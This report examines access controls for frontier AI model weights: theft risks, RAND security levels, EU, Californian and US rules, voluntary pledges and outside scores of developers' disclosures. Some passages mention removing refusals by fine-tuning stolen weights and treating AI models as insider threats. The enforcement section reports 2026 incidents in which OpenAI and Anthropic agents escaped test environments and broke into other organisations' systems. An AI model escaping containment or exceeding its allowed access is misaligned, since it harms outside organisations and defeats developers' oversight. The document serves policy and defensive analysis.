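# Required and voluntary access controls for frontier AI model weights: adoption, causes of the gap, and what works

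## Model weights, theft and access controls

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Chatbots and similar systems run on neural networks, which are programs that pass an input through many layers of connected units. Each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another, and training adjusts the weights repeatedly to reduce the model's errors. The finished weights are stored as files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model. An *access control* is any measure that determines who or what may reach a system or file, and on what conditions.

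Such controls matter most for *frontier models*, those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Some controls on frontier weights are legal duties, and others are only promises by the developer. No study has directly compared how far developers adopt required and voluntary controls, so the evidence is indirect: legal texts, developers' disclosures, interviews, the record of other industries, field measurements and incident reports.

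### What a copy gives away

Much of the vocabulary of weight security comes from RAND (2024), a study by a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Costs have risen since, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second International AI Safety Report with guidance from experts in over 30 countries, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers must also pay for talent and infrastructure, as RAND's lead author Sella Nevo pointed out in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*.

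Someone who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of developing it. To use the model, the thief needs computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), which may be possible to infer from the weights. RAND estimated the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. At that rate, the $78 million spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

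A stolen copy of the weights does not include the training data, the training code or the know-how of the people who built the model, so it will not by itself let a thief train a successor. Those other assets are also much harder to secure. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it for their work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of the know-how problem, describes weights as "concrete files in well-defined locations". A frontier model's files run to terabytes, so they are slow to move and easier to monitor, and most work with a model does not require anyone to read them directly. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he spent almost half of his time thinking about "protecting that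 one file".

### Why the safeguards stay behind

A product such as ChatGPT consists of a model and the software around it. Filters block harmful requests and answers, logs record what users do, and staff can close abusive users' accounts. These safeguards run on the developer's servers, and a thief who copies the weights does not get them. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, made the same point about models that people run on their own machines. Developers are less able to monitor use and misuse of those models than of models they serve through a website or a programming interface.

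Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes the weights, so a stolen copy keeps it. But anyone who holds the weights can easily remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the behaviour they want. Bengio and colleagues describe this for models whose weights are public, and the same method works on stolen weights.

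Removing hazardous material from the training data gives more durable protection, because a stolen copy of the model will lack that knowledge too. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. The developer cannot update or recall a stolen copy, so any protection must be in place before the theft.

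### Closed weights only

Theft is only an issue when the developer keeps the weights private. Anyone can download Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, and RAND left such models out of its study because securing particular copies of a public file has no value. With closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 or OpenAI's GPT-5, users send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. The same company can release both kinds of model. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, the same year it released GPT-5.

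Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. If that is right, stealing a closed model's weights gives a thief at most about a year's lead over anyone who can download an open model. Rivals can also imitate a closed model by training their own on its answers, a technique called distillation. Controls on the weight files do not prevent this, because distillation does not require access to them.

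### Where the weights live and who can reach them

Model weights start out in a training cluster, a data centre full of linked chips. Training software saves the model at intervals to avoid losing weeks of work in a crash, so copies of a nearly finished model exist well before its release. The engineers who run the training job, the cluster's administrators and the technicians with physical access to the machines can all reach these copies. Some developers rent the cluster, in which case the owner's staff may have access too.

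The weights then go to storage, usually with backups. Storage administrators and anyone who holds the decryption keys can access them. Researchers copy the weights for further training and testing, and RAND counts this research environment as one of five where weights need protection.

Inference servers run the finished model for the company's staff or for customers. Each group of servers loads a complete set of weights into memory, where they are unencrypted on ordinary hardware. Customers see only the model's answers, but operations engineers and any attacker who takes over the serving software may be able to reach the weights themselves. A developer cannot disconnect these servers from the network because a commercial model has to be available online at all hours.

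Staff devices are the least controlled of the places where weights are kept. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on the highest level of protection, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. She expected developers to scale this back. The device's owner, the company's IT department and anyone who gets malware onto the device can reach a copy stored there. Even a laptop with no weights on it can hold logins to the servers. RAND pointed to the breach at LastPass, a password manager, where the attackers began by exploiting an outdated media program on one employee's personal computer.

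Cloud partners and large customers may run the model in their own facilities. Their administrators, technicians and suppliers then have the kind of access that the developer's staff have elsewhere, and the developer depends on its contract terms to govern that access. RAND warned that attackers can steal weights despite otherwise comprehensive security if a less secure copy exists somewhere.

Some of those with access are AI systems. Thiergart argued that developers should treat capable AI models inside a data centre as a new type of insider threat, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noted that coding assistants with broad access to a company's code can reveal restricted information to users who lack permission to see it. A count of authorised employees may therefore understate how many accounts can reach the weight files.

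### The main controls

*Multi-factor authentication* (MFA) requires at least two kinds of proof to log in, such as a password and a code from a phone. An attacker who steals an engineer's password through a fake login page therefore can't log in with the password alone. But the attacker can also use the fake page to ask for the code, then pass both on to the real site within seconds. *Phishing-resistant MFA* prevents this by tying the proof to the genuine site or device, so that a fake page can't capture and reuse it. The usual example is a hardware key built to the FIDO (Fast Identity Online) standard, which works only at the web address where its owner registered it.

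None of this helps if the attacker is the engineer, or has taken over her machine after she logged in. Other controls limit what a valid login can do:

- *Least privilege* gives each person or program only the access its task needs. An engineer who works on the chat interface can send the model prompts but cannot read the weight files.
- *Two-person authorisation*, which RAND calls multiparty authorisation, makes a sensitive action depend on more than one person. A job that exports weights starts only after a second named engineer has approved it.
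- An *egress limit* caps how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. One terabyte takes a little over two hours to leave through a connection of one gigabit per second, and about three months through one of one megabit per second.
- *Confidential computing* uses hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated while it is being processed. A cloud provider's administrator who copies the server's memory gets only scrambled data.

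Experts disagree about how strictly to apply least privilege. Some of those RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the lost productivity. Part of the disagreement disappears if staff can work with the model through an interface that prevents copying, because they then have access without being able to take the file.

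Access controls also leave some routes open. RAND listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, in nine categories that include unpatched software, stolen logins, bribery, supply-chain tampering, eavesdropping on hardware and armed break-ins. Investing heavily against one category does not make up for a weakness in another.

### Attackers and security levels

How much protection model weights need depends on who might try to steal them. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of *operational capacity* (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five *security levels* (SL1 to SL5) by the class of attacker each should stop.

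| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, own hacking infrastructure | SL2: can likely thwart most moderate-effort or untargeted attacks |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but real access | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
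| OC4: leading state-backed groups, standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5: most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

The classes of attacker differ greatly in capability. In a press release on the study, RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state would have more than an 80 percent chance. The study's estimates assume the target is an average technology company with only commonplace security.

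The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. A company at SL2 may be well defended against outside hackers but unable to reliably stop a disgruntled employee, because the scheme includes insiders only from OC3 upward. RAND's claims also get weaker at the higher levels. It says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most attacks of the corresponding class, and in 2024 it thought no one could yet achieve SL5.

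RAND listed suggested measures for each level as guidance for security teams, and said the lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer that says it has reached SL3 is therefore claiming it could stop certain attackers, and implementing the listed measures does not prove that.

### What "adopted" can mean

One access control is a hardware key for everyone who can read the weights. This control is *required on paper* if a law obliges developers to use it, and *promised* if a developer has announced that it will issue the keys. It is *in place* once every account that can read the weights needs a key, including old, neglected service accounts. It is *independently verified* once somebody outside the company has checked, for instance by trying to log in without a key. A control can also be in place without a law or promise.

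Claims about adoption often shift between these meanings. A *self-attestation*, a firm's own signed statement that it meets a requirement, is evidence that a control is in place, but it is not verification without an outside check. Many developers' safety policies make security measures conditional on the capabilities of a future model, so a developer may have neither kept nor broken a promise because it does not yet apply.

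In May 2025 Thiergart, an informed outsider, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. She was estimating the security they had in place, based on her dealings with the companies, and said that none of it was publicly stated. Her estimate is useful, but no inspector has confirmed it.

Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that adoption of stronger security could be required, incentivised or voluntary. A *binding requirement* is a duty in law or contract whose breach carries a penalty or the loss of a benefit. A law applies to every developer within its scope, whether or not they agree, while a contract condition applies only to firms that want what the other party offers, such as a government order or an insurance policy. Thiergart's suggestion that policymakers tie cheaper electricity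 to a given security level would work like a contract condition, since a developer could decline the cheap power and leave its security unchanged. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no authority can enforce as such, although breaking it may damage the developer's reputation.

The *uptake gap* is the difference between the controls that are required, promised or recommended and those in place. It is hard to measure because information about the controls in place comes mostly from developers, whereas anyone can read a statute or a published pledge.

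## What laws and pledges require of developers

Rules on weight security differ in how much they specify. Some name a control, such as MFA for every account that can read the weights. Others set an outcome, such as "adequate" protection, and let the developer decide how to achieve it. The loosest only require a developer to describe its practices. This matters for the adoption gap because an inspector can test whether a named control is in place, while a company and a regulator can disagree about what counts as adequate.

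The two main laws in force, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, do not name multi-factor authentication (MFA) or any other login control. A European code of practice names MFA, but signing it is optional, and signatories can substitute other measures. The advice to use phishing-resistant MFA comes from voluntary guidance.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if its headquarters are elsewhere (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Its duty to secure models applies only to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, set the threshold for this category at 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training (*EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles, 2025).

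*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of these models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not specify measures or define "adequate". *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage in the Act, lists model theft and unauthorised access among the dangers to consider and suggests securing weights through measures such as "cyber and physical access controls". Recitals help courts and regulators interpret a law but do not create duties themselves.

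It is less clear whether the duty protects a model before its release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, but the recital refers to protection along "the entire model lifecycle". Under a narrow reading, the duty would not cover nearly finished copies in a training cluster, which a thief would want just as much as the released version.

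The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now request documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

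### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, partly specifies what "adequate" means. Independent experts wrote it, and its Safety and Security chapter applies to the same advanced models as Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

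A signatory first sets a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. This minimum is closest to SL3 in RAND's scheme. The goal must include state hackers only if the developer expects them, so two signatories with similar models could set quite different goals.

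The signatory must then implement the measures in the code's Appendix 4. Several deal directly with access to weights:

- MFA appears twice, once for the company network and once for the weights themselves. The developer must authorise "only required software and persons" to reach the weights and check those permissions at least every six months.
- The developer must limit how many people can reach the weights through an interface that lacks special protections against copying.
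- Interfaces to the weights need such protections, for instance a cap on the rate of output. This works like an egress limit.
- An internal register must list every device and location that stores weights, and an alert must go off if someone copies them to an unmanaged device.
- Stored weights need strong encryption, with the keys on a dedicated security chip. Confidential computing is on the list too, "as appropriate".
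- Employees and contractors who might be able to read or change the weights must pass background checks.

This is far more specific than Article 55, but it still leaves much unspecified. It does not require phishing-resistant MFA, so a login code sent to a phone would appear to be enough. It limits the number of people with access but gives no figure, leaving each developer to settle a question that divided RAND's experts. It does not include two-person authorisation.

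Signatories can also omit a listed measure, perhaps because of how their systems are set up, if they use "alternative security mitigations that achieve the respective mitigation objectives". MFA for the weights is meant to prevent unnecessary access to them, so a developer might argue that isolated machines in a guarded room achieve this without MFA. This flexibility is sensible if a better control comes along, but it means that a missing control does not prove a breach. Developers may also phase measures in as a model becomes more capable.

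The code exempts from its security commitment any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. If the gap between open and closed models is as short as Bengio and colleagues estimated, a closed model could become exempt within about a year of its release. Article 55 has no such exemption, and the developer may well keep guarding the model for commercial reasons.

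The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, checks compliance mainly through developers' own reports. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must prepare a Model Report that describes its Security Goal, all the security measures it has implemented and how they meet the goal. The report must also state how closely the measures follow guidance such as RAND's study and justify any substitute measures. The office receives the report with only the redactions that national security laws require. Signatories must normally update the report every six months for their most capable models.

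The code also lists outside security reviews, but only where "internal expertise is inadequate" and as appropriate to the risk, so a confident developer could decide that it needs none. The Model Reports are therefore largely self-attestation, although signatories must include any available outside security reviews, subject to confidentiality. If signatories comply, the AI Office should know more than anyone else about which controls are in place. The public does not see this information; European Commission guidance directs providers to file the reports through a secure platform, and the Act requires confidential treatment of trade secrets and other information obtained under Article 55.

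### Who signed, and what a signature does

By April 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to weights. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

A developer that does not sign the code is still subject to Article 55. It has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", whereas a signatory can rely on the code to show compliance until the EU publishes a formal standard. The Commission also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Refusing to sign therefore puts a developer at a disadvantage, but the code does not meet the definition of a binding requirement. It sets no fines of its own, and to penalise a signatory that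 dropped MFA, the Commission would have to establish a breach of the Act itself.

Gardhouse and colleagues credit the code with extensive cybersecurity measures, but argue that wide discretion for providers and industry involvement in setting standards could dilute the Act's constraints. They are writing about AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight, rather than weight theft. Their concern still applies to weight theft because a signatory chooses its own Security Goal and makes the case for its own substitutes.

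### EU enforcement so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He describes the AI Office's approach before then as very cooperative. A law-firm article on Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, gives 29 August, but the news outlet Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August.

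Some of the EU's questions to AI developers were about weight theft. In *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the EU wanted to be sure models had good cybersecurity and physical protection. She said the main point was to learn how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing a model. She confirmed, without naming them, that some developers of the most advanced models had received these questions. Other developers did not receive the questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

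*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received EU requests, but fewer had to account for their security. Mätzler notes that only providers of models with systemic risk got the extra questions on Article 55, and Euractiv and Mondaq both describe a separate set of copyright questions to more than 30 companies.

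Accounts differ on when a company can be fined for ignoring such a request. Euractiv reported that a fine would follow only after the Commission had sent another request. Mondaq describes a stricter rule, under which ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly is grounds for a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

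In autumn 2026, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quoted Virkkunen on 9 November as saying that the Commission had sent both companies more questions the previous Friday. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission approached them in October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that her staff had learned of some from the press. She also said that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

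Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reported that the replies arrived on 24 November and that the Commission had imposed no penalty.

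These later inquiries concern agents getting out rather than theft, but they still have some bearing on weights because the code counts a model that copies itself out of the company as an insider threat and lists sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) as a defence. They may also test how far the Act applies before a model is released. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research.

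The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments struggle to provide the expertise and money that supervision requires. The Commission has not published any figures on how many developers use a given control, either from the August requests or from any other source.

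### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's approach to "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The law does not specify what those practices should be.

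The law requires only large developers of frontier models to publish a framework. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and a large developer is one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company with an equally powerful model must publish a basic transparency report for each release, but not a framework. The law also does not define "unreleased," which might cover any weights the public cannot download, including those of a model sold as an online service, or only those of models not yet on sale.

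A developer chooses what its framework says but must then follow it. If a company's framework says that everyone who can read its weights uses a hardware key, but some accounts need only a password, the company is not complying and the state can seek a penalty. The statement may also violate a separate ban on materially false or misleading claims about compliance, unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company that promises only "industry-standard access controls" in its framework commits itself to much less.

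SB 53 makes some voluntary commitments enforceable. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, described it that way, and a press release on the California State Senate website said it "codifies these voluntary commitments". His earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further. An analysis for the California State Assembly said it would require developers to create and implement comprehensive safety and security protocols.

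A company can also weaken its framework without anyone's approval, although it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. It can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity if it describes the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keeps the full text for five years. Such redactions are reasonable, since a detailed account of the defences would help an attacker, but they also prevent outsiders from telling whether the controls behind a short security chapter are strong or weak.

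A fine under SB 53 would be small for companies of this size and would hurt them mainly through the publicity. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the fine, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. The EU's 3 percent fine would come to $600 million for a company with annual turnover of $20 billion.

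SB 53 is also a poor source of information about weight thefts. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and ran it quietly, the developer would have no duty to report it unless the theft also led to another harm on the law's list. California will publish anonymised summaries of the reported incidents every year from 2027, but thefts could have occurred even if a summary includes none.

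*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued for stronger duties. It preferred New York's RAISE Act, which, in the version legislators passed in 2025, required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections. This outcome-based requirement would let the state challenge poor protections even if a company had described them honestly. The group also wanted federal agencies to have the power to turn industry best practices into minimum standards. SB 53 contains no such power over security measures, and the yearly review it requires covers only the definitions of who is subject to the law.

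New York later amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's model, so the praise for the 2025 version may not apply to the law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York law's penalties are higher than California's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, which California's SB 53 does not. An auditor could look for the password-only accounts in the example above, but what counts as a failure would depend on the standard the auditor applies.

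### US federal duties that lapsed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models, with an initial threshold of 10^26 operations. The reports had to cover who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. Like California's law, the order required developers only to describe their protections, but the descriptions went to the government and could therefore be franker. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

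In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models. Companies that wanted easier permission to build large data centres abroad had to meet physical, digital and personnel security conditions. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

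Neither measure lasted long enough to show whether legal requirements improve weight security. Companies that added controls because they expected the export rule may have kept them, but nobody has published a before-and-after comparison.

### Voluntary pledges

The White House commitments of July 2023 predate all of these laws. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased weights. This included limiting access to people whose jobs required it, running a programme to detect insider threats and storing the weights in a suitably secure environment. Neither Article 55 nor SB 53 mentions limiting access by job, which is the core of least privilege. Other companies joined later, but the pledge did not provide for inspections or penalties.

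At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries made the same general promise to invest in cybersecurity and insider safeguards for weights, but without the detail about jobs. The group was broader than the American one and included Mistral AI, Samsung, the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute and China's Zhipu AI. The companies also agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, which SB 53 later required of large developers in its scope.

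The federal government returned to voluntary arrangements in 2026, with an order on 2 June and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An external auditor would be an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no outside check. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a signatory could ignore an auditor's findings without legal penalty under it.

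The overlap between these lists makes it hard to compare required and voluntary adoption. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made the 2023 and 2024 promises, signed the EU code and joined the 2026 accord, and their most capable models are the kind that the EU and California set out to regulate. If one of them gave all its engineers hardware keys, outsiders could not tell which law or pledge had caused it, or whether the company would have done it anyway.

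### Industry and government guidance

The strictest wording on logins comes from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its brief *Foundational Security Practices* recommends phishing-resistant MFA and advises against login credentials that never expire. It also recommends least privilege, encrypted weights and "quorum-based access", the two-person authorisation that the EU code leaves out.

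The Forum based the brief on its members' publications and discussions with their security experts, aiming to record a consensus. It is therefore hard to argue that the legal texts are weaker because the industry considers phishing-resistant MFA impractical. However, the brief is weak evidence of adoption. It includes no count of firms that follow its recommendations, and the Forum cautions that these may not suit every firm in every situation.

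*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a guide from the National Security Agency (NSA) and other US and allied security agencies, gives similar advice. It recommends phishing-resistant MFA for access to information and services. It also advises encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for protecting keys. The guide is mainly for organisations that deploy AI systems, including the cloud partners and large customers that may hold copies of a developer's weights.

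Voluntary guidance can develop into formal standards. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, but the government intended it to feed into a global standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). In the EU, a formal standard under the AI Act would eventually replace the EU's own code of practice, and a company that met the standard would be legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covered. If such a standard included phishing-resistant MFA, developers would have a strong reason to adopt it even though the Act does not mention it.

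### The main texts compared

| Text | Legal force | Controls it names | Verification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | None; "adequate" protection | Commission can request documents and evaluate models | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with Article 55 | MFA, access limits, encryption, output limits and others; substitutes allowed | Reports to the AI Office; outside reviews in some cases | None of its own |
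| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | None; developer describes its own practices | No security audit; ban on false statements | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | 2025 version: none, only "reasonable" protections; amended since | State oversight | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | None; developer reports its measures | Reports to the Commerce Department | No longer applies |
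| White House commitments, 2023 | Voluntary | Access only for staff whose jobs need it; insider-threat detection | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | None; general cybersecurity and insider safeguards | None | None |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls in general | External auditor | None |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | Industry guidance | Phishing-resistant MFA, least privilege, two-person authorisation, encryption | None; recommends audits | None |
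| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Government guidance | Phishing-resistant MFA, encryption, keys in a hardware security module | None | None |

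## What developers say they do, and how outsiders score it

Regulators may see confidential accounts of a developer's security, but everyone else must rely on what the company publishes. Several groups have scored these documents. Because the scores measure disclosure, they can understate or overstate a company's security. A company may not mention a control it uses, or may announce one that covers only some of its accounts.

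### Scores on the White House pledge

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments by the end of 2024. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own wording. Three indicators concern weights, one for each detail of the pledge: a secure environment, insider-threat detection and access limited by job.

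A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it met the indicator. The researchers used documents released up to 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed about 76 percent of the time. The whole team settled their disagreements.

Companies averaged 53 percent across all 30 indicators, but weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments. The paper's abstract puts that average at 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero, while the results section puts it at 22.9 percent. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which is counted as zero in the abstract's figures but has all three points in the detailed score tables.

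Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three points, and Amazon and Google each earned one. The scores depend a lot on wording. Anthropic missed its third point because it described tools for managing access but did not specifically say that it restricted access to weights. OpenAI and Microsoft both described a secure research environment with access controls, but neither got credit for an insider-threat programme. Amazon missed that point because the researchers found no evidence specific to Nova, its flagship model.

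Many of the zeros are barely relevant to the theft of frontier models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment made little sense for signatories that largely do not develop models. Meta also scored zero, but it lets anyone download its Llama models, so only its unreleased weights needed protection. Excluding Palantir, five companies scored points, and all five sell access to closed models. Together they earned 8 of a possible 15 points, or 53 percent. That is much higher than the headline figure, but these companies still had no public documentation for nearly half of what they had promised on weights.

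The pledge did not specify what evidence would show that a company had kept it. Some companies published progress reports containing statements that outsiders cannot check, such as "we're prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models". Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence is needed and require companies to report publicly, for instance after six months.

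### Scores on safety frameworks

Most leading developers also publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Their 65 criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets a score from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

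Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so a low score does not mean a company is behind its peers. A framework that combined the best provision found for each criterion would score 54 percent.

Two of the scores directly concern theft. One covers a developer's security measures, which the researchers call containment. Sixty percent of that score depends on how precisely the framework defines the measures, and 40 percent depends on proof that they are sufficient. Strong outside verification can replace both parts. The other score covers security targets, or how clearly the framework states the protection needed at each level of model capability.

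| Developer | Security measures | Security targets |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 49% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 40% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 10% |
| G42 | 34% | 90% |
| Nvidia | 30% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 75% |
| Cohere | 19% | 25% |
| Meta | 10% | 75% |
| Magic | 6% | 50% |
| xAI | 0% | 25% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% |

Developers that set clear security targets are often vague about the measures for meeting them. Google DeepMind and Meta scored 75 percent for stating how secure a model must be, but much less for explaining how they would achieve it. OpenAI described its measures in some detail but did not say what level of protection would be enough. Outsiders need both to judge a framework, because they cannot tell from a list of measures alone which attackers the company expects to stop.

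Amazon came first on measures, with nearly three pages on its security infrastructure. It names its encryption standard and the certified service that stores its keys, which it also sells to cloud customers. It verifies some of its measures with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified. That earned it the highest score for proof of sufficiency, 50 percent. Eight of the 12 developers scored 10 percent or less.

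Outside verification of these measures was weaker still. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, at 25 percent each, and seven developers scored zero. G42, a United Arab Emirates company, scored 90 percent on security targets, but SaferAI had helped write its framework.

Neither audit scores multi-factor authentication (MFA), two-person authorisation or egress limits separately, so neither shows what share of developers claim to use hardware keys, let alone what share actually do.

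### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is more recent and much broader. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades are not security ratings. The institute says it "cannot assess" investments in protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose them. Containment is only part of one indicator, which covers how a company's framework treats risk. The experts could also decide how much each indicator counted within its area, so no one can work out a separate grade for weight security from the results.

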